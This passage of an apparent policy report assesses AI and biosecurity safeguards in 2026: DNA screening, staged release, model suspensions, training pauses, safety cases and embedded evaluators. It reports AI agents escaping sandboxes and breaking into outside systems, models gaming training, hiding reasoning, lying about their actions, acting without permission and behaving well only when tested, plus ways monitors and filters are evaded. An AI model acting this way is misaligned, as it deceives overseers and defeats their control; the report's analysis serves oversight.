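In a full screening check, the seller first verifies who the customer is and whether the customer has a plausible reason to buy. Software then compares the order with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Many matches are harmless because dangerous organisms share genes with ordinary relatives, so a trained biologist reviews anything the software flags. The reviewer may ask what the work is for or request proof that the laboratory has safety approval. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the seller refuses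 the order, keeps a record and, in serious cases, informs the authorities.

The most obvious gap is that some sellers don't screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen, and the consortium has put their share of the world market at about 80%. Suppose they would catch 95% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a seller at random, in proportion to market share, would have a 76% chance of being caught, while a buyer who looked for a seller that doesn't screen would have no chance of being caught. Extending the check to every seller would raise both chances to 95%. Because the increase is much larger for the second buyer, the case for a legal duty to screen rests mainly on buyers who would seek out sellers that don't.

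Screening also fails at companies that do it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 sellers, and that 36 had shipped them. The test shows that a check meant to catch naive customers can miss a determined one. But the orders came from an organisation that biologists would trust, so a terrorist might have found fewer willing sellers, and would still have needed considerable skill to make a virus from the pieces.

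AI may widen this gap. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers judged this from computer predictions and did not make the toxins, so their results don't show how many would have been harmful. The study still shows that sellers have to keep updating the software as design tools improve.

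A laboratory can also make its own DNA on a benchtop machine instead of ordering it from a seller. Screening then has to happen inside the machine or through a connection to its maker, and the owner has ample opportunity to tamper with the screening.

In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders began as voluntary guidance. A 2024 White House framework then told federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screened. In May 2025, an executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the start of 2026, no federal statute required every seller to screen. British guidance was voluntary. The European Commission had proposed a duty to screen in its Biotech Act of December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states had not yet approved it.

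Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that a package of safeguards would remove most of the added risk from AI, but they assumed that the law would require screening. Without such a law, careful buyers can avoid screening, so a government cannot count on the same benefit.

### How the barriers compare

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested the five side by side.

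| Barrier | Cost | Time to build | Against an accident | Against a deliberate adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | High, with slower research | Months for the basics, years for level 5 | Good against accidental leaks | Useful against criminals, unproven against the most capable states |
| Isolated testing | Moderate, with delays and less realistic tests | Weeks to months | Very good if staff check it before each run | Uncertain, since capable agents look for gaps |
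| Organisational rules | Low in money, but work slows down | Days to write, longer to become habit | Good while people take alerts seriously | Stops a lone insider better than a group |
| Chip controls | High for new designs, with costs to privacy | Months for software, years for hardware | Little help | Depends on keeping the chip's owner from tampering |
| DNA screening | Low per order, plus expert review | Software exists, but laws can take years | Good against careless orders | Good against novices, weak while some sellers don't screen |

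A developer on a small budget should probably start by deciding who may stop a run and by testing its sandboxes before it uses them. Both are quick, and either might have prevented some of the 2026 break-ins. They are not enough against an AI system that keeps probing or a state that wants the weights. The defences that might stop those adversaries take years to build, so a developer that starts work on level 5 security only when a model needs it would leave the model exposed in the meantime.

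The barriers also protect against different failures. Sandboxes and approval rules no longer help once somebody has stolen the weights, and the developer's security doesn't stop a competitor from publishing an equally dangerous model. DNA screening still works in both cases. It covers only one kind of harm, but it is much harder to evade by switching to another model, because the attacker still has to get the DNA from somewhere.

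## Restrictions on release, internal use and timing

A developer has more control over its own model than over the market for DNA or the chips in someone else's data centre. It can decide whether to train the model, who may use it and how soon. In 2026, AI companies and the US government tried most of the possible restrictions, so there is now some evidence about how they work.

### The range of options

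The options in this table run from the most restrictive to the least.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | Can the developer tighten it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Every harm from the model, including theft and harm inside the company | All the model's benefits, and ground lost to rivals | Nothing to tighten, and training can start later |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Sales, and outsiders' chance to find faults or prepare | Yes, by limiting staff access or deleting the weights |
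| Vetted users | Most misuse by strangers | Sales, the work of checking users, and help for defenders who aren't on the list | Yes, but users keep what they have learned |
| Hosted access with some functions withheld | Easy misuse of those functions | Refusals of harmless requests | Yes, by changing the filters |
| General hosted access | Little, although the developer can monitor use and close accounts | Harm by users whom the developer doesn't notice | Yes, with disruption for customers |
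| Published weights | Nothing, once people have copies | Any further control over the model | No |

A developer can loosen a restriction at any time, but tightening one stops only future use. If a criminal has already used a hosted model to find a flaw in a bank's software, they will still know about the flaw after the developer closes their account.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 100 units of benefit and hosted access would bring 80. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous enough to do 2,000 units of harm. A developer that hosts the model would notice the danger and withdraw access after a tenth of the harm. The expected results are

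Published weights: 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 0

Hosted access: 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 70

Publishing would be the better choice only if the chance of danger were below about 1.1%. Hosting's advantage here depends on someone noticing the danger early, so a company that hosts a model without monitoring it gives up some of the benefits of publication for little added safety.

### A head start for defenders

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix those flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

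Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports 97 patches, possibly because it also counts less serious flaws. Some of the delay was normal, since the industry usually allows 90 days for a repair before anyone publishes the flaw. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to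 report flaws more slowly.

The value of the head start therefore depends on how fast people can repair software as well as on how long rivals take to catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It had estimated that its scans would turn up nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. Even at 300 patches a month, four times the total number of patches so far, repairing them would take 13 months.

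Anthropic responded by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. A larger group can repair more software, but each new member is another place where an attacker could obtain a login. Anthropic required new members to meet its security standards before joining.

Nobody has measured how many attacks the limited release prevented. It probably helped companies that repair their own code more than projects where a volunteer has to read every report. It also had a commercial cost. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of Anthropic, the company's Dario Amodei said that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

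### Withholding dangerous functions

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocked a request, a less capable model answered instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the filter is likely to reach only harmless material. This inconveniences ordinary users, such as programmers whose routine questions look suspicious. Anthropic later narrowed the classifiers for biology, which had also been blocking requests that were almost certainly benign.

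A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But Anthropic itself judged that the model was ready, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what had changed in that last week.

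OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI said the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety policy, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The public version, released in September, refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

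Users need to know when a developer has limited a model's help. Anthropic had also limited how much Fable 5 would help people develop frontier AI models, without telling them when the limit applied. A researcher could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do. After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

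### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving access to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

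The government feared that hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Its concern came from a report in which Amazon researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter itself gave no details of the national security concern.

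The government did not publish the order either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send private letters restricting chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used the law this broadly.

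Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have used another model. The suspension also left the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help without it for two weeks. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the model back in service, although anyone with the report and access to the other models could check the comparison.

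The technique reportedly amounted to asking Fable 5 to repair a piece of code. In the AI newsletter *AI #173*, thezvi argued that no filter could separate attack from defence finely enough to block it, since a model that can repair a flaw must be able to find it. The newsletter also argued that blocking the technique would make the model less useful to programmers. The first claim was wrong, because Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The second was right, because the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

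On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Cyber Security News (2026) reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models and work with the government on how to release future ones. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the department had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

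The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, which would be valuable in a real emergency. But a developer can restrict access selectively only to the extent that it knows who its users are. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' identities, it might have kept hospitals and security teams connected while it cut off everyone else. Identity checks reduce privacy, and a developer can't introduce them for millions of people within a few hours.

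### Cancelling a release

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

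Cancellation protected the public from these faults, and customers lost little, since they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The risk from the underlying model remained, because OpenAI hoped to train it further and use it for later versions.

Further training could remove the faults or only make them harder to see. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He would want evidence that the improvement carries over to other situations. Barez welcomed the cancellation but said such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

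### Risks inside the company

Keeping a model from the public does not prevent theft of its weights, misuse by an employee or harmful behaviour by the model itself. In July, for example, agents from a test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. They included a research prototype more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Inc. Russia.

In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described similar worries to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. According to Business Today's summary of the Axios report, the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones, and researchers cannot reliably control how these models behave in internal tests. Some models have learned to bypass safety restrictions to score higher in training. Some hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which weakens one of the main ways of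 monitoring them. Some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

These are second-hand accounts from people the public can't identify, so they are poor evidence of how common the behaviour is. But the companies agree with their employees on the main point. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. In August, OpenAI wrote that building and testing a model inside the company becomes riskier as models improve, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

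Internal use can be more dangerous than public use. Staff work with the newest model before testing is finished, and they may switch off its safeguards to measure what it can do. Unlike a customer's copy, the model may have access to the company's code and computers. It may also help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a flaw in one model could affect the training or monitoring of the next.

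Withholding a model from customers could increase these risks, because the company can use the spare chips to run more copies for its own research. It also gives outsiders less chance to discover what the model can do. A government that sees only public models may underestimate how soon it needs to prepare.

A company can also restrict internal use in stages. It might begin with sealed tests, then give access to a small safety team, then to all staff, and finally let the model work on its successor. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. According to Scripps News, Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

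### Pauses after incidents and delays in advance

A developer can also change a model's release date without changing who is permitted to use it. The four cases below are the main ones from 2026.

| Company and month | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Training of one model involved in the break-in | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned training run | The same incident, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level |
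| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of incidents involving AI agents |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. During the August pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tried to break into them and expanded its monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

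In one of the incidents behind the September pause, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports these incidents and OpenAI's statement that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

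Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He said the company had acted "proactively", without an incident or a credible concern that one had happened, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.

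The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI is only partial. OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to a capability Astra might have, before the model had done any harm with it. Anthropic's delay also followed incidents, because its models had broken into outside organisations earlier in the year, even if no particular incident prompted the delay.

Pausing after an incident works only if somebody notices the incident, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' first break-ins. But an incident gives engineers a specific fault to repair, whereas a company that pauses before any incident has to guess which faults matter most.

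Delaying training protects against more risks than delaying release, because once a powerful model exists, thieves can try to steal its weights and staff can start using it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to secure the weights and improve the next model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people want. Both are easier to do before training than afterwards.

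Anthropic has put some of the time into security. Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a report in a Russian magazine, says that Anthropic had already moved dozens of specialists to security, was moving more than 100 others, and had built isolated computing environments for the weights. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how many were serious.

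### A waiting period between generations

Amodei also proposed a delay that would repeat with every new frontier model. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon.

Under the rule, a company that finishes training a model must wait before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can study the model in the meantime. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

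The effect depends on how far apart the generations are. If they come 120 days apart and the whole wait is added to that time,

Increase in the cycle = length of the wait ÷ 120 days

| Wait | Time between generations | Increase | Generations per year | Limit if all other work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | – | 3.0 | None |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | 2.7 | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 2.0 | 6 |
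| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | 1.7 | 4 |

The last column shows why a waiting period can work as a speed limit. If AI systems did nearly all the research and each generation took only days to build, the wait would make up most of the cycle. Under a 60-day rule, there could be only about six generations a year. A 14-day rule would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. The limit applies to each chain of models that help build one another, so a company with two chains could release models more often.

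At present, the percentages in the table are upper bounds, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If it is 80% as useful to them as the new one, they lose a fifth of a day's progress for each day they wait. Waits of 14, 60 and 90 days would then lengthen the cycle by about 2%, 10% and 15%.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that means a generation takes 120 days instead of 240, the proposed 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 210 days, which is still shorter than it was without AI.

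The 14-day wait is a third as long as Anthropic's other delay, a single six-week postponement. Over three generations, the waits add up to the same six weeks.

Amodei also suggested two broader ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies that build safeguards sooner. OpenAI's leaders published a related proposal on the same day. Their proposal would require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

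### Objections and replies

The most common objection to any delay is that rivals won't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead.

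Amodei argues that a company should sometimes delay anyway because of a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and competitors copy the practices to win the staff back. He says he has seen this happen with recruits almost every time. It may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is less convincing for a delay, because a competitor gains ground directly by not copying it. Anthropic has also reduced the effect of its own delay by continuing smaller-scale work, which Amodei says will recover part of the lost time.

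A law would make all American rivals wait, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a 60-day wait slows them to two-thirds of their former speed. If Chinese developers kept up their own pace, they would catch up in 18 months. With a 14-day wait, catching up would take nearly five years. The National reports that Amodei would address this by combining the wait with tighter controls on chips, on China's remote use of data centres and on the theft of weights and methods. These controls would have to slow Chinese developers about as much as the wait slows American ones, and nobody has shown that they can.

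An international agreement would be a more direct answer. In June, OpenAI's leaders proposed an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The organisation would need a way to check whether its members had slowed down.

The problem is harder with open models because no developer can monitor or withdraw them. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, to find new flaws in real software. Like other safeguards, restrictions on release lose their value once attackers have an equally good substitute. Until then, they give defenders time, so a developer should compare its restricted model with each strong new open model.

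Other critics suspect that large companies want rules to keep out small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says nothing about controlling the regulator, despite having much to say about controlling AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged a similar difficulty in July, saying the hard part was finding a way to slow down that neither closed the market to competitors nor looked like collusion.

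The waiting period should do little harm to newcomers, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and so would hold back the leaders and give others a chance to catch up. Audits and risk assessments are more likely to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. A legislator worried about this could support the waiting period but exempt small developers from audits and risk assessments until their models become dangerous.

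Testers may also find very little during a short wait. Suppose that, working at a steady rate, they would find a certain fault once every 60 days on average. They would have a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days, 63% in 60 days and 78% in 90 days. Testing four times as intensively would raise the 14-day chance to 61%, so the amount of testing matters as much as the length of the wait. Increasing either one doesn't help much if the model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

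Amodei claims only that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and he says Anthropic may extend the 14 days. That is a reasonable case for trying the procedure, but it doesn't show that 14 days would be enough to catch a dangerous model.

The most practical objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it is doing any of this. Tech Trenches points out that the public never saw the original date for the training run and won't see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research is exempt as safety work, though a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it more capable.

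There is some outside evidence that the training delay is real. Anthropic mentioned the delay to investors in an October filing, made before it sold shares to the public, and false statements in such a filing carry legal penalties. The filing doesn't give the delay's dates, but it shows that the delay was not invented for the November essay. Evaluators already working inside Anthropic could check compliance with the 14-day rule from records of which models its researchers used, if the company gave them access and let them publish their findings.

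## Checking the measures and making them binding

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a preventive measure works, because most of the time none would have happened without the measure either. A town with a rotten levee stays dry in any year without a flood. Judging a measure therefore requires other evidence that it works, and some reason to believe that the developer will keep it once it becomes expensive.

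### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a safeguard fails in a fraction p of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a filter gets through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. If people send a model a million dangerous requests a year, a filter with that record might still let 10,000 through. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

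The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence. Four years without one can't on their own rule out a yearly risk of 50%, because at that risk there would still be a 6% chance of four years without a catastrophe. Most people have other reasons to think the risk is far lower, but this record adds little to them.

Even these modest bounds hold only if later cases resemble the trials, and attackers deliberately look for cases that don't. A filter may block 300 direct requests for help with a weapon but miss the same request when somebody spreads it over ten innocent-looking messages. Once an attacker discovers this, the filter will fail on close to 100% of that attacker's requests, however well it did in the trials.

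A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, only the trials it fails to detect are informative. If it failed to detect 30 of the 300, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real use is about 10% instead of 1%. The tester usually doesn't know how many trials went undetected, so can't calculate this bound.

Testers can learn more by trying to make the safeguard fail. If a company plants 100 known attacks in its ordinary traffic and a monitor misses 12, the company has an estimated miss rate of 12% and 12 examples to study. Testers who break a filter can report how long it took, and planners can compare that with the time a real attacker might spend.

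### How a safety case works

A safety case brings such evidence together. It starts with a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and breaks this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. An argument explains why the evidence supports each claim, and the authors state their assumptions. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers now use it for cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

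A developer that wants to let a new model write code inside the company might include the following argument in its safety case.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Using the model for internal coding is very unlikely to lead to a loss of control |
| Smaller claim | If the model tried to sabotage the company's code, staff would stop it before it did lasting damage |
| Argument | A monitor reads the model's sessions, it recognises sabotage, and staff can act on an alert before the code goes into use |
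| Evidence | Records of which sessions the monitor read, 600 staged attempts at sabotage, and timed drills |
| Assumption | Real sabotage would look like the staged attempts |

Suppose the monitor caught all 600 staged attempts. By the rule above, it probably misses no more than 0.5% of attempts like these. But records show that it reads only 95% of sessions, because one team's tools aren't connected to it. Sabotage in a random session would therefore escape the monitor up to 5.5% of the time, and a model that could identify the unread sessions could escape it every time. Connecting that team's tools would help far more than improving the monitor, but a developer that looked only at the test result might not notice this.

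The assumption needs its own support. Staff might ask an outside group to invent new kinds of sabotage, or check whether the monitor also catches subtle faults that a model introduced by accident. If the developer can't support the assumption, it can narrow the claim, for example by letting the model write only code that people will review line by line.

AI researchers often leave out the middle of this structure. Feakins and colleagues cite a published framework in which test evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Test scores can show that a model failed certain hacking tasks, but someone still has to argue that a model that fails them couldn't carry out a serious attack, even with better tools or a skilled person helping.

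Feakins and colleagues also object to how researchers divide a model's lifecycle into stages. One proposal calls for a separate safety case for the first stage of training. This separation makes it harder to see how a choice in training leads to a later danger, such as when a developer adopts a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The same proposal implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker models. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments probably matter more for powerful models, since staff who work with a powerful and poorly understood system need better habits.

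They also criticize the idea of turning successful safety cases into fixed standards. Regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid fixed rules, so that each operator would have to think about its own plant. A developer that copies last year's safety case may end up with what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made.

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a recent safety case had missed the aircraft's dangerous design flaws, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A firm acting as independent adviser had endorsed the work.

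Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, because arguing for a conclusion harms their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. Both sides worry that developers will argue for a conclusion instead of examining the risks. A regulator can make this less likely by asking for the strongest evidence against the safety case's main claim and by giving the case to reviewers who gain nothing from approving it.

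A safety case is also only as complete as its list of dangers. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Feakins and colleagues criticise mainly research sketches, so their work doesn't show how well a carefully built case would perform. A safety case for the tests involved in the 2026 break-ins would at least have required evidence beforehand that the environment was offline.

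### Evaluators inside the company

When a developer writes its own safety case, outsiders usually can't see the evidence. Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, a tester who sees only the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

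The proposed remedy is to place evaluators inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish conclusions about it.

METR's work at Anthropic is the main test of giving outside evaluators inside access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without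 revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. In October, SecureBio was in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

METR says the non-public evidence for its earlier review of an Anthropic risk report consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. The reviewers had to know what to ask for. Under the new arrangement, evaluators have their own login and can look through records that nobody thought to send them.

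They can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

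METR then made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied data on tests, computing, staff and AI use. They estimated that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

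METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. This is better than having to trust Anthropic, but other experts can't check METR's reasoning, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November, it signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access to selected material for set projects falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

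Apollo's project resembles a review of one branch of a safety case. Six people will spend four months testing claims, for example that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that staff could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers will at least know that information is missing.

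Giving evaluators access doesn't solve the problem of who chooses and pays them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator who expects to lose a large contract over a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody asks. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

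Even a fully independent evaluator can verify only what has happened and what the company has in place, such as which models staff use, whether the monitors run, and how people handled past alerts. Both insiders and outsiders must still rely on judgement to predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has seen.

### Commitments that a developer can rewrite

An evaluator who finds a danger can report it, but the developer still decides what to do. A frontier safety policy is meant to settle that decision in advance, before a finished model and a launch date make caution harder. Zhang and colleagues describe policies in which the developer announces how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would call for stronger protection, and what that protection will be. The developer might promise that if a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, it will release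 the model only with classifiers that block such help and with tighter security for the weights.

Chinese organisations have proposed similar policies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A developer whose model approaches a yellow line would add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line could lead to limits on further development or release.

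Such promises have an obvious weakness, since the company that makes them can also change them. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped this pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are its plans for future safeguards.

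A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models may soon come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. It also can't work as a general rule. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to stop.

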